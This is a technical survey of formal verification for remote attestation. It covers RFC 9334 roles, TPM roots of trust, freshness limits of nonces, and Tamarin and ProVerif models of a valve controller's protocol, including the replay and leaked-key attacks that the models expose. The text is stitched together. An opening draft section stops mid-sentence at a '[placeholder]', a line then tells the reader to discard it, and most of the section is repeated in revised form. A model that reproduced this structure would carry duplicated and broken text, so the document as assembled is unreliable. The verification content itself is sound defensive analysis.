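# Formal verification of remote attestation protocols and architectures

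## What remote attestation is and what can be proved about it

Remote attestation is a procedure by which a device gives a distant party evidence about the software it runs, so that the party can decide how far to trust it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a bank's server that might refuse to deal with a machine that cannot show it is in a good state, and a manufacturer that might release a confidential machine-learning model only to devices that pass such a check. This document, RFC 9334, is the reference architecture of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2021) places designs on a range from software alone to dedicated hardware, with hybrids in between that add a few secure components to an otherwise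 cheap device.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design has a stated property, with a computer program finding or checking the proof. Attestation is a good target for it because a broken scheme keeps producing reports that look right, and the remote party keeps accepting them.

### A valve that opens only for a proof

Suppose a chemical plant has a controller on one of its valves. To open the valve, a computer must send the controller a command and a formal proof that the command obeys a written safety rule, such as keeping the tank's pressure below a set limit. The controller moves the valve only if a small program on it, the proof checker, accepts the proof. The checker is certified, meaning that its developers have proved that it accepts only valid proofs. The plant's operator is in another city. Before she lets this controller operate the valve, she wants to know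 that it is running the certified checker and not a doctored copy that accepts everything.

The plant is invented, but real programs do gate other programs this way. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) describes RockSalt, which checks whether a binary program follows the rules of Google's Native Client sandbox. RockSalt's developers proved it correct against a mathematical model of the x86 processor. Some proposals for controlling AI systems also rely on similar devices.

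### One exchange, step by step

The operator's question takes five steps to answer.

1. A server acting for the operator, the attestation verifier, picks an unpredictable number *n* and sends it to the controller. Such a number is a nonce, a "number used once".
2. Code on the controller that the checker cannot alter computes a measurement *m* = H(*c*). Here *c* is the checker's program code and H is a cryptographic hash function, which condenses any input to a short string in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result.
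3. The controller signs both values with a secret attestation key *sk*, giving σ = Sign(*sk*, (*n*, *m*)), and sends back *n*, *m* and σ. Together these are the evidence.
4. The attestation verifier tests the signature with the matching public key, confirms that *n* is the number it sent, and compares *m* with a reference value, the hash of the approved checker.
5. The operator's control system receives the result and either connects the valve or leaves it locked.

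Without the signature, anyone could copy the approved hash and send it. The nonce stops an attacker who has replaced the checker from replaying good evidence recorded earlier.

The nonce does less than it seems to, though. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, it establishes only that the signing happened after the attestation verifier chose the number, while the signed values may be much older. Say the answer comes back within two seconds, but the controller measured its checker when it last started, thirty days ago. The signature is fresh and the measurement is a month old. To bound the age of the measurement, the attestation verifier has to add two intervals and compare the sum with a threshold:

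(time of appraisal − time of nonce) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < threshold

With a threshold of one hour, the thirty-day-old measurement fails. But the device under examination reports the second interval, so the test works only if the attestation verifier already trusts the part of the device that reports it. Signed timestamps are an alternative if the device has a trustworthy clock, but many protected environments do not have one. Even with a measurement of age zero, the software can change before the result is used.

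### Who takes part

RFC 9334 names the parties, and most later work uses its terms. The attester is the device that produces evidence, here the controller. The attestation verifier (plain "Verifier" in the RFC) appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result. The relying party, here the operator's control system, acts on that result. The attestation verifier relies on an endorser, usually the manufacturer, to vouch that the device can measure and sign properly, and on a reference value provider to supply the hashes of approved software. The attestation verifier and the relying party each apply policies written by their respective owners.

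These supporting roles are easy to overlook, and an analysis that leaves them out can miss attacks. For example, an attacker who can add the hash of a doctored checker to the list of reference values does not need to break any cryptography, because the checker's true hash will then match the list.

Protocols also differ in the route their messages take. In what the RFC calls the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the attestation verifier, gets a result back and presents that result to one or more relying parties, perhaps hours later. The result can be out of date by then, so a proof about a passport-model protocol has to cover reuse of the result. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the attestation verifier for appraisal.

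RFC 9334 defines no concrete protocol, and Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether a protocol addresses the threats they list until someone writes it. "Conforms to RFC 9334" is therefore not a machine-checkable security claim. A draft among the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* extends the architecture with further detail on endorsements and reference values.

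### Roots of trust

A tampered-with checker that computed its own hash could return the approved one, so something else has to measure it. The RFC therefore divides the attester into a target environment, which is the software being measured, and an attesting environment, which does the measuring and which the target cannot interfere with.

Most machines measure their software in a chain. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader and then starts it, the bootloader does the same for the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can then measure an application such as the proof checker. Before handing over control, each piece must record its measurement of the next piece where the next piece cannot rewrite it. The chain begins with code that nothing has measured. This code is a root of trust, a part of the device that everyone assumes behaves correctly because no other part could detect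 its misbehaviour. The attestation verifier has no evidence about this code and must rely on someone's endorsement of it.

Many computers place part of this foundation in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component, often a separate chip, that stores keys and measurements out of the main processor's reach. A platform with a TPM has three roots of trust, and the TPM supplies two of them, one for storing measurements and one for reporting them. The third is for taking the measurements, which starts with the first instructions that the main processor runs after a reset. The TPM records whatever hashes this startup code sends and will sign them even if they are false.

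The TPM prevents software that can ask it for signatures from getting a fake report signed with a genuine attestation key. It uses these keys to sign only digests it has computed itself, and it starts every report about its internal state with a fixed marker value. If outside software submits a message that starts with the same marker, the TPM will not approve it for signing with an attestation key.

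### Which program runs, and what it does

*Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) made the classic objection to the attestation described so far: the relying party wants assurance about a program's behaviour, but attestation only identifies its binary. An attested program can have bugs or be malicious by design. Lists of approved hashes also scale badly, the paper argues, because users apply patches in different combinations. Twenty optional patches already allow 2²⁰, or about a million, versions of one program. The paper proposed a trusted virtual machine that inspects or monitors the code it runs and attests to properties of that code instead of its hash.

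The valve controller suggests another answer. Its checker is small and seldom changes, so the list of approved hashes can be very short, and a proof about the checker's code can supply what the hash lacks. Two claims then combine: "this controller runs the program with hash *h*" and "the program with hash *h* accepts only valid proofs". Coker, Guttman and colleagues, in *Attestation*, ask for something similar when they argue that attestation claims need an explicit meaning, so that an appraiser can derive a decision from several of them. I would not call the objection answered in general, [placeholder]

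The draft above broke off at a stray placeholder, so discard it. This is the complete section.

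## What remote attestation is and what can be proved about it

Remote attestation is a procedure by which a device gives a distant party evidence about the software it runs, so that the party can decide how far to trust the device. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published as RFC 9334, is the reference architecture of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. Its examples include a bank's server that might refuse to deal with a machine that cannot show it is in a good state, and a manufacturer that might release a confidential machine-learning model only to devices that pass such a check. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2021) places designs on a range from software alone to dedicated hardware, with hybrids in between that add a few secure components to an otherwise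 cheap device.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design has a stated property, using a computer program to find or check the proof. Attestation is a good target for it because a broken scheme keeps producing reports that look right, and the remote party keeps believing them.

### A valve that opens only for a proof

Suppose a controller operates a valve in a chemical plant. To open the valve, a computer must send the controller a command and a formal proof that the command obeys a written safety rule, such as keeping the tank's pressure below a set limit. The controller moves the valve only if a small program on it, the proof checker, accepts the proof. The checker is certified, meaning that its developers have proved that it accepts only valid proofs. The plant's operator works in another city. Before she puts the valve under this controller's command, she wants to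 know that the controller is running the certified checker and not a doctored copy that accepts everything.

The plant is invented, but there are real programs that gate other programs this way. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) describes RockSalt, which checks whether a binary program follows the rules of Google's Native Client sandbox. RockSalt's developers proved it correct against a mathematical model of the x86 processor. Some proposals for controlling AI systems also rely on devices that work this way.

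### One exchange, step by step

The operator's question takes five steps to answer.

1. A server acting for the operator, the attestation verifier, picks an unpredictable number *n* and sends it to the controller. Such a number is a nonce, a "number used once".
2. Code on the controller that the checker cannot alter computes a measurement *m* = H(*c*). Here *c* is the checker's program code and H is a cryptographic hash function, which condenses any input to a short string in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result.
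3. The controller signs both values with a secret attestation key *sk*, giving σ = Sign(*sk*, (*n*, *m*)), and sends back *n*, *m* and σ. Together these are the evidence.
4. The attestation verifier tests the signature with the matching public key, confirms that *n* is the number it sent, and compares *m* with a reference value, the hash of the approved checker.
5. The operator's control system receives the result and either connects the valve or leaves it locked.

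Without the signature, anyone could copy the approved hash and send it. Without the nonce, an attacker could record good evidence, then replace the checker and replay the recording.

The nonce does less than it seems to, though. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, it establishes only that the signing happened after the attestation verifier chose the number, while the signed values may be much older. Say the answer comes back within two seconds, but the controller measured its checker when it last started, thirty days ago. The signature is fresh and the measurement is a month old. To bound the age of the measurement, the attestation verifier has to add two intervals and compare the sum with a threshold:

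(time of appraisal − time of nonce) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < threshold

With a one-hour threshold, the thirty-day-old measurement fails the test. But the device being examined supplies the second interval, so the test works only if the attestation verifier already trusts the part of the device that reports it. Signed timestamps are an alternative if the device has a trustworthy clock, but many protected environments have none. Even a measurement of age zero leaves a gap between check and use, because the software can change a moment later.

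### Who takes part

RFC 9334 names the parties. The attester is the device that produces evidence, here the controller. The attestation verifier (plain "Verifier" in the RFC) appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result. The relying party, here the operator's control system, acts on that result. The attestation verifier also needs input from an endorser, usually the manufacturer, which vouches that the device can measure and sign properly, and from a reference value provider, which supplies the hashes of approved software. The attestation verifier and the relying party each apply policies written by their own owners.

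These supporting roles are easy to overlook, but leaving them out of an analysis is dangerous. An attacker who can add a doctored checker's hash to the list of reference values can make that checker pass without breaking any cryptography.

The route of the messages also varies. In the RFC's passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the attestation verifier, gets a result back and presents that result to one or more relying parties, perhaps hours later. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the attestation verifier for appraisal. A passport result can become out of date while the attester holds it, so a proof about a passport-style protocol has to cover reuse of the result.

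RFC 9334 defines no concrete protocol, and Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that until someone proposes one, nobody can tell whether it addresses the threats they list. "Conforms to RFC 9334" is therefore not a security claim that a machine could check. A draft among the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* extends the architecture with more detail on endorsements and reference values.

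### Roots of trust

If a program computed its own hash, a tampered version could return the approved hash instead. A separate component therefore has to measure it, so the RFC divides the attester into a target environment, which is the software being measured, and an attesting environment, which measures the target and which the target cannot tamper with.

Many machines measure their software in a chain. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader and then starts it, the bootloader does the same for the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can then measure an application such as the proof checker. Before handing over control, each piece must record its measurement of the next piece in a place where the next piece cannot rewrite it. The first code in the chain, which nothing has measured, is a root of trust, a part of the device that everyone assumes behaves correctly because no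 other part could detect its misbehaviour. The attestation verifier has no evidence about this code and has to rely on somebody's endorsement of it.

Many computers place part of this foundation in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component, often a separate chip, that stores keys and measurements out of the main processor's reach. A platform with a TPM has three roots of trust: one for measurement, one for storing the results and one for reporting them. The TPM provides the roots for storage and reporting, but measurement starts with the first instructions that the main processor runs after a reset. The TPM records and signs whatever hashes that code sends, even if they are false.

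Software that can request signatures from the TPM still cannot get a fake report signed with an attestation key. These keys sign only digests that the TPM itself has computed, and every report about the TPM's internal state begins with a fixed marker value. If outside software submits a message that begins with the same marker, the TPM will not allow an attestation key to sign it.

### Which program runs, and what it does

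In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) made the classic objection that hash-based attestation identifies a binary, while the relying party wants assurance about its behaviour. An attested program can still have bugs or be malicious by design. They also saw that lists of approved hashes scale badly, since users apply patches in different combinations. Twenty optional patches allow 2²⁰, or about a million, different versions of one program. They proposed a trusted virtual machine that inspects or monitors the code it runs and attests to properties of that code instead of its hash.

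The valve controller suggests another possible answer, because its checker is small and seldom changes. The list of approved hashes can therefore be very short, and a proof about the checker's code can establish how the program behaves, which the hash alone does not. The claim that "this controller runs the program with hash *h*" can then be combined with the claim that "the program with hash *h* accepts only valid proofs". Coker, Guttman and colleagues call for something similar in *Attestation*, where they argue that attestation claims need an explicit meaning so that an appraiser can derive a decision from several of them. The objection still applies to the rest of the controller's software, which is probably larger and changes more often. Every patch to the checker also needs a new proof as well as a new hash.

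### Four kinds of proof

Symbolic protocol analysis checks whether an attacker who controls the network can defeat the exchange by manipulating messages. The analyst writes messages as algebraic terms and cryptography as equations. For example, Dec(Enc(*m*, *k*), *k*) = *m* states that whoever holds the key *k* can undo an encryption. If the model has no other equation, the attacker cannot decrypt without *k*. The attacker may intercept, block, alter and invent messages, but can compute only what the equations allow. Tools such as Tamarin and ProVerif search for an attack or prove that none exists in the model. For the valve, the property might be that whenever the attestation verifier accepts evidence for nonce *n*, a genuine controller signed that evidence after the attestation verifier sent *n*.

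The symbolic method assumes perfect cryptography, and its results depend on which equations the model includes. *SoK*, a survey of computer-aided cryptography by Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues, warns that leaving out a valid equation silently weakens the modelled attacker. *CryptoVampire* (2023) cautions that a protocol can be secure in the symbolic model and still fail because of a weakness in the real cryptography.

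Computational proofs address that weakness by modelling messages as strings of bits and attackers as probabilistic programs with limited running time. A scheme is (*t*, ε)-secure if no attacker running for time at most *t* breaks it with probability above ε. The proof is usually a reduction, which turns any attacker who forges evidence with probability *p* into a program that solves some hard mathematical problem with probability *p′*, where *p* ≤ *p′* + ε and the running times are close. The evidence is therefore unforgeable if nobody can solve the problem. Some reductions give a weaker bound, in which *p′* is multiplied by a loss factor. If that factor is 2⁴⁰ and attackers can solve the problem with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the proof guarantees only that they forge evidence with probability at most 2⁻⁶⁰.

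Nonces illustrate the difference between the two models. In a symbolic model, two fresh nonces are never equal. In practice, random 64-bit nonces have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one repeat after 2³² exchanges, and a repeat lets an attacker replay old evidence. With 128-bit nonces, the chance drops to about 2⁻⁶⁵.

Computational proofs are harder to automate. *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve* (2025) reports one for attestation, written in a library for the proof assistant Rocq. The proof is 2,356 lines long, with 1,470 of them in the component for the attestation protocol. Such a proof still assumes that the underlying problem is hard and that the attestation key stays secret inside the device.

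The hardware has to keep the key secret, and model checking is one way to check that it does. A digital circuit has finitely many states, so a program can check whether every reachable state satisfies a given property. Engineers often write the property in linear temporal logic, which describes what must hold at every step or eventually. One such property for the controller that guards the key is G(*key read* → *attestation code running*). G means "at every step", so the property holds only if no other software ever reads the key. The number of possible states doubles with each bit of memory, so checking a small controller is far easier than checking a whole processor. A proof about the controller alone assumes that the processor sends it the correct signals, and any model check assumes that the factory builds the circuit as designed.

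Program proof is used to check properties of the code itself, such as whether the checker accepts only valid proofs on every input and whether the measuring routine hashes all of the checker. Barthe cites the seL4 operating-system kernel, for which a project proved integrity and restrictions on information flow with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. These proofs rely on a mathematical account of what each instruction does. They can also miss leaks if they cover only one run at a time. Checking whether the signing code reveals its key through timing requires comparing pairs of runs that differ only in the key and should look identical from outside.

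A full claim about the valve controller needs several of these proofs together.

| Layer | What must hold | How people establish it | What they take as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | The attestation verifier never accepts replayed or forged evidence | Symbolic analysis, computational proof | The key stays secret; the device measures correctly |
| Code | The checker accepts only valid proofs; the measuring code hashes all of it | Program proof | The safety rule is the right one; the language behaves as specified |
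| Compiler | The machine code does what the source does and leaks no more | Verified compiler, or proof about the machine code | The processor follows its specification |
| Processor design | Instructions work as specified; other software cannot reach the key | Model checking and other hardware proofs | The chip matches the design |
| Manufactured chip | The chip matches the design and resists physical attack | Tests, inspection, the maker's endorsement | The maker's honesty and the reach of the tests |

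The separate proofs do not automatically combine into a proof of the whole system. Barthe notes that a compiler can be correct by the usual definition without preserving security properties, and that mainstream compilers insert branches that depend on secrets into code written to avoid them. The controller can therefore leak its key through timing even if the program's proof is sound and the compiler is correct.

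The bottom row has no proof. Birkholz and colleagues observe that if the manufacturer generates attestation keys outside the device and copies them in, each key must exist unencrypted somewhere in the factory, where it may be protected only by locked doors and limited access. Someone who copies a key there can sign evidence for a controller running any software, and the attestation verifier will accept it.

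## Stating the claim and modelling the protocol

No standard formula expresses "this evidence is trustworthy". *Bridging Theory and Practice* (Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand, 2026) collects the security properties that 53 studies checked with the symbolic tools Tamarin and ProVerif. It leaves remote attestation out of its list of basic properties because remote attestation combines several of the others. Anyone who verifies an attestation protocol therefore has to choose the properties first, and a correct proof can be worthless if they are poorly chosen.

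### The properties

Both tools log events as a modelled protocol runs, and most properties are formulas about the order of those events. The properties for the valve controller mainly use three events. Asked(*d*, *n*) marks when the attestation verifier sends nonce *n* to device *d*. Signed(*d*, *m*, *n*) marks when *d* signs measurement *m* in answer to *n*, and Accepted(*d*, *m*, *n*) marks when the attestation verifier accepts that answer. The suffix @*i* gives an event's position in the run, and K(*x*) means that the attacker knows *x*.

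Key secrecy means that the attacker never learns the attestation key *sk* that the factory put into device *d*:

∀ *d*, *sk*, *i*: Made(*d*, *sk*)@*i* ⇒ ¬∃ *j*: K(*sk*)@*j*

The operator wants secrecy only as a means to authenticity. Authenticity means that whenever the attestation verifier accepts a device's measurement for a nonce, that device has signed that measurement for that nonce.

∀ *d*, *m*, *n*, *i*: Accepted(*d*, *m*, *n*)@*i* ⇒ ∃ *j*: *j* < *i* ∧ Signed(*d*, *m*, *n*)@*j*

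In his 1997 ranking of authentication properties, Gavin Lowe calls this property "non-injective agreement" and places it third of four levels. The *Property Specification* chapter of the Tamarin Prover manual has template formulas for all four. The weakest level, aliveness, requires only that the device once took part in the protocol. A controller that once signed the hash of a doctored checker would meet this requirement, so a claim to have proved "authentication" can mean almost nothing for attestation.

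Freshness also requires the signature to come after the question, so Asked(*d*, *n*) must precede Signed(*d*, *m*, *n*). *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) splits freshness into two formulas for its own protocol. One requires that the attestation verifier issued every nonce it accepts, and the other that it never accepts the same nonce twice. Neither requires a device to have signed anything, so they need a separate authenticity formula.

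One-to-one agreement, the top of Lowe's ranking, means that each acceptance has its own signing. If the control system opens a connection every time it sees good evidence, accepting one answer twice would let a single attestation cover two connections. Morio, Ivanov and Künnemann (2026), in *A Sound Translation from Tamarin to ProVerif*, show that this property is equivalent to authenticity plus a uniqueness formula:

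∀ *d*, *d′*, *m*, *m′*, *n*, *i*, *i′*: Accepted(*d*, *m*, *n*)@*i* ∧ Accepted(*d′*, *m′*, *n*)@*i′* ⇒ *i* = *i′*

If the analyst wants to excuse cases in which a key has leaked, the excuse has to appear in both halves.

Binding ties evidence to the machine or connection it is supposed to attest to. Without it, a compromised machine can mount a relay attack by passing its challenge to a healthy machine and presenting that machine's answer as its own. To express binding in a formula, Signed and Accepted each take an extra argument for the machine or connection, and the two values must match.

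No single run can violate anonymity, so the analyst compares two systems, one in which the same controller attests twice and one in which two controllers attest once each. If the attacker cannot tell which system is running, the evidence is unlinkable. Tudorache and colleagues write this as P(*s*) | P(*s*) ≈ P(*s*) | P(*t*), where P is the device's role in the protocol, *s* and *t* are identities, and ≈ means no observer can distinguish the two systems.

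Keeping values secret is not enough for this. In an example from the Tamarin manual, a program publishes a random value *a*, keeps another value *b* secret, and encrypts one of the two with a public key. The attacker never learns *b*. But the attacker can encrypt *a* with the same public key and compare the results, which reveals which value the program encrypted. (In a symbolic model, encrypting the same value twice gives the same ciphertext unless the modeller adds randomness.)

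### What the attacker can do

Both tools give the attacker control of the network, but the modeller must decide which channels count as part of it. PRA-TLS attests an ordinary application that calls into an enclave, a region of memory that the processor protects from other software. The application may be malicious, so Sasaki and colleagues gave the attacker control of the messages between it and the enclave, even though these never leave the machine. They modelled TPM commands as internal steps that the attacker cannot access, because an access-control policy reserves the TPM for one trusted program. Their proof therefore depends on the Linux kernel enforcing that policy.

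Modelling leaked keys requires a rule that gives the attacker a device's key and records the leak. The property must then make exceptions for some leaks, since nobody can authenticate a device whose key the attacker holds. The choice of exceptions matters a great deal, as the example below shows.

A malicious device is a genuine device that the attacker controls. A symbolic model can often represent it as a device whose key leaked at the start. The attacker may also be able to obtain false credentials. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2024) models SPDM, a protocol by which hardware components attest to each other, and lets the attacker obtain certificates in honest devices' names for keys the attacker made.

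Models of compromised software usually let the attacker choose the program but assume that the code measuring it is honest. In the Tamarin model in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), for example, an enclave signs its identity and a nonce with a hardware key. Every party in a Tamarin model follows its own rules, so the enclave always runs its program correctly and the proof cannot reveal a faulty one.

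Timing and other side channels are out of reach for any symbolic attacker, as *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025) points out.

### Version A: the device signs only the measurement

A Tamarin model represents the current state as a bag of facts and has rules that change it. Each rule lists the facts it uses, the events it logs and the facts it produces. Using a fact removes it from the bag, unless its name begins with an exclamation mark. Fr(~x) supplies a new random value, Out(x) sends a message to the attacker and In(x) receives one from the attacker. A dollar sign marks a public name.

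Here is the valve controller's exchange with the nonce left out of the signature:

```
builtins: signing, hashing

rule Make_device:
  [ Fr(~sk) ]
  --[ Made($D, ~sk) ]->
  [ !Sk($D, ~sk), !Pk($D, pk(~sk)), Out(pk(~sk)) ]

rule Leak:
  [ !Sk($D, sk) ]
  --[ Leaked($D) ]->
  [ Out(sk) ]

rule Challenge:
  [ !Pk($D, pkD), Fr(~n) ]
  --[ Asked($D, ~n) ]->
  [ Waiting($D, pkD, ~n), Out(~n) ]

rule Attest:
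  [ !Sk($D, sk), In(<c, n>) ]
  --[ Signed($D, h(c), n) ]->
  [ Out(sign(h(c), sk)) ]

rule Accept:
  [ Waiting($D, pkD, n), In(s) ]
  --[ Eq(verify(s, h('checker'), pkD), true),
      Accepted($D, h('checker'), n) ]->
  [ ]

restriction Equality:
  "All x y #i. Eq(x, y) @ i ==> x = y"
```

In Attest, the attacker supplies the number *n* and the program *c* that the device runs, and the device hashes *c* honestly. The device sends only the signature because the attacker can already compute the rest. The restriction at the end discards every run in which the signature check in Accept fails.

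Tamarin calls a property to be checked a lemma. This one is the authenticity formula with an excuse for a device whose own key leaked earlier:

```
lemma authentic:
  "All d m n #i. Accepted(d, m, n) @ i
     ==> (Ex #j. Signed(d, m, n) @ j & j < i)
       | (Ex #r. Leaked(d) @ r & r < i)"
```

It covers freshness too. Nobody can sign for a random nonce before the attestation verifier has produced it.

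Version A fails the lemma. The attack takes four steps:

| Step | Rule | What happens | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make_device | The factory makes valve1 | Made(valve1, *sk*) |
| 2 | Attest | While valve1 runs the real checker, the attacker sends it any number *x* and records the signature | Signed(valve1, h('checker'), *x*) |
| 3 | Challenge | The attestation verifier sends a new nonce *n* | Asked(valve1, *n*) |
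| 4 | Accept | The attacker replays the recorded signature | Accepted(valve1, h('checker'), *n*) |

Nobody signed anything for *n*, and no key leaked. The attacker could have replaced the checker between steps 2 and 3 with a program that accepts everything.

### Version B: the device signs the nonce too

The repair changes one line in each of two rules. Attest now ends with the first line below, and Accept makes the check in the second:

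```
  [ Out(sign(<n, h(c)>, sk)) ]

  Eq(verify(s, <n, h('checker')>, pkD), true)
```

Version B satisfies the lemma, and the proof is short enough to follow by hand. Tamarin works backwards from an assumed violation, in which the attestation verifier accepted an answer for *n* although device *d* never signed for *n* and *d*'s key had not leaked. It then searches for rules that could have led to this violation.

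Only Accept logs an acceptance, so the attacker must have had a signature on *n* and h('checker') under *d*'s key. The attacker either computed this signature or got it from Attest. Computing it requires the secret key, which leaves the device only through Leak, and the assumption excludes a leak. If the signature came from Attest, *d* itself ran that rule, because each key belongs to one device, and logged Signed(*d*, h('checker'), *n*), which the assumption also excludes. Both cases contradict the assumption, so no violation exists. In Version A, the second case leads to no contradiction because the signature fits any nonce, and tracing that case back to its start yields the replay.

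Version B also has one-to-one agreement. The Waiting fact has no exclamation mark, so the Accept rule uses it up and the attestation verifier accepts each nonce only once. If a modeller made the fact permanent by adding the mark, the lemma above would still pass, but the uniqueness formula would fail.

### Version C: any key in the group will do

Suppose the operator has thousands of controllers and does not want to keep track of which key belongs to which valve. She lets the attestation verifier accept a signature under any of their keys:

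```
rule Accept:
  [ Waiting($D, pkD, n), !Pk($E, pkE), In(s) ]
  --[ Eq(verify(s, <n, h('checker')>, pkE), true),
      Accepted($D, h('checker'), n) ]->
  [ ]
```

The lemma now fails even without a leak, because valve2 can answer a challenge meant for valve1. The operator might settle for less and ask only that some controller in the group signed. This means replacing the second line of the formula with

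```
     ==> (Ex e #j. Signed(e, m, n) @ j & j < i)
```

while still excusing only a leak of valve1's own key. The weaker lemma holds as long as every key stays secret. One leak from another device breaks it:

| Step | Rule | What happens | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make_device | The factory makes valve1 | Made(valve1, *sk₁*) |
| 2 | Make_device | The factory makes valve2 | Made(valve2, *sk₂*) |
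| 3 | Leak | The attacker extracts valve2's key | Leaked(valve2) |
| 4 | Challenge | The attestation verifier challenges valve1 | Asked(valve1, *n*) |
| 5 | Accept | The attacker signs *n* and h('checker') with *sk₂* | Accepted(valve1, h('checker'), *n*) |

No controller signed for *n*, and valve1's key is still safe. The lemma would hold again if it made an exception for a leak of any key in the group, but it would then guarantee nothing about any controller once someone had compromised one of them. Anonymous attestation schemes face the same problem, which is harder for them because they deliberately hide which device signed.

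### The same protocol in ProVerif

In ProVerif, the modeller writes each party as a small program that receives, computes and sends. Version B's device looks like this, with the exclamation mark now meaning "run any number of copies":

```
!( in(c, (code: bitstring, n: bitstring));
   event Signed(d, h(code), n);
   out(c, sign((n, h(code)), sk)) )
```

ProVerif translates such programs into Horn clauses, which are if-then statements about what the attacker can learn. Baelde, in *Protocol Equivalences*, gives the translation for a program that encrypts whatever it receives. By the same method, and leaving the event aside, the device above becomes

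attacker(*code*) ∧ attacker(*n*) ⇒ attacker(sign((*n*, h(*code*)), *sk*))

Other clauses describe what the attacker can do alone, such as hashing a known value. ProVerif then combines the clauses to check whether they imply a violation. If they do not, the property holds.

The clauses leave out how often a step can happen, which makes the search fast but sometimes produces false attacks. For example, a device might encrypt a secret twice under a key *k*, publish the result, and then decrypt a single message for whoever asks. The attacker can remove only one layer of encryption, but a clause can apply any number of times, so the secret follows from the clauses by decrypting twice. ProVerif tries to turn such a derivation into an actual run, and if it cannot, it reports that it could not prove the property. *ProVerif with Lemmas, Induction, Fast Subsumption, and Much More* (Blanchet, Cheval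 and Cortier, 2022) added features that avoid some false attacks.

### What the verdicts mean

In both tools, "proved" means that no run of the model violates the property, however many devices and sessions the run includes. Because of this generality, either tool may run forever. The tutorial *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (2017) explains that secrecy is decidable if the number of sessions is bounded, but undecidable in general if it is not.

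Loops are a common reason why Tamarin's search doesn't finish. If a controller replaced its attestation key every month and signed each new key with the old one, a backward search for the origin of this month's key would lead to last month's key, then to the one before, and so on. The modeller can stop this with a helper lemma, for example that every key goes back to one made in the factory. Tamarin proves the lemma by induction and can then use it in other proofs. Cremers and colleagues needed nine helper lemmas to prove one property of SPDM, the integrity of measurements authenticated with certificates. ProVerif can also run forever, deriving new clauses, but *Automatic Verification of Correspondences* (2008) proves that its method always finishes on "tagged" protocols, which mark different encrypted or signed messages with different constants.

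"Attack found" takes more interpretation, because a counterexample from Tamarin is always a real run of the model, but the model may be wrong. *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (Islam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 16 experienced users, 12 of whom had used Tamarin. Asked how they deal with counterexamples that are not realistic attacks, ten of those 12 said they analyse them by hand, and eight said they correct the model.

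Tamarin and ProVerif seem reliable. Morio and colleagues translated Tamarin models into ProVerif automatically and compared the verdicts. Excluding protocols that use XOR, which the translation only approximates, both tools reached a definite answer on 238 properties and agreed on 237. The translation had already flagged the model behind the one disagreement as incomplete. But both tools were checking the same models, so their agreement cannot show that a model matches its protocol. In a survey by Islam and colleagues, half of the users said that the lack of a systematic way to check this limits their confidence in their own models.

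### Signs of an empty proof

Suppose a modeller makes a mistake in Version B, so that the device signs the hash first and the nonce second while the attestation verifier checks for the opposite order. No honest answer passes the check. The authenticity lemma still holds, because it only restricts runs in which the attestation verifier accepts something, so the protocol appears secure even though it does not work.

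The remedy is a second lemma, which asks Tamarin to find at least one successful run:

```
lemma can_finish:
  exists-trace
  "Ex d m n #i. Accepted(d, m, n) @ i
     & not (Ex e #r. Leaked(e) @ r)"
```

The last line is easy to forget, but without it the broken model also passes this test, because an attacker with a leaked key can sign the values in the expected order. Sasaki and colleagues include a lemma of this kind for PRA-TLS, and Cremers and colleagues checked 15 sanity runs alongside their 13 main security lemmas. A single successful run is easy to achieve, so a large protocol needs a check for each of its modes.

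An attacker who is too weak is harder to notice. If the modeller deletes the Leak rule, Version C passes its weaker lemma. It also passes if a restriction allows Make_device to run only once, because the group then has a single member and only that member's key can leak. Tudorache and colleagues use such a restriction in a small example of a signature scheme, where one key pair is enough, but it would hide the attack in a model of a group.

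How the model is structured can also weaken the attacker. The Attest rule measures the program and signs the result in one step, so Version B cannot represent a controller that measured its checker thirty days ago and signs today. To cover that gap, a modeller has to split the rule in two and let the attacker change the program between measuring and signing. Writing each party as a fixed sequence of steps carries a similar risk, and Cremers and colleagues say it would have hidden the attack they found on SPDM.

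A property can also hold trivially because its condition never occurs. Key secrecy as written above applies only to keys that appear in a Made event. If the rule that produces that event can never run, the formula is true even if another rule broadcasts every key. An excuse that is too broad has the same effect, as in Version C, where the leak of any key counts as an excuse.

An easy way to test for many of these faults is to break the protocol on purpose. Version A is Version B without the nonce in the signature, so if the nonce is removed from a sound model of B, the tool should find the replay attack. If it still reports a proof, the model rules out attacks that the protocol allows.

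## Modelling a TPM's registers and authorisation

In Version B, the device hashes its program and signs the result in one step. On a computer with a TPM, the startup programs measure one another as they run, and the TPM keeps a running record of the measurements and signs that record when someone asks. A model of such a computer needs memory that lasts from one exchange to the next, which protocol tools often handle badly.

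### Registers and quotes

The TPM records measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs), which hold 160 bits each in TPM 1.2. Ryan (2009) explains in *Introduction to the TPM 1.2* that software adds a measurement *m* by "extending" a register. The TPM replaces the register's old value *p* with H(*p*, *m*), and nothing can reverse this step.

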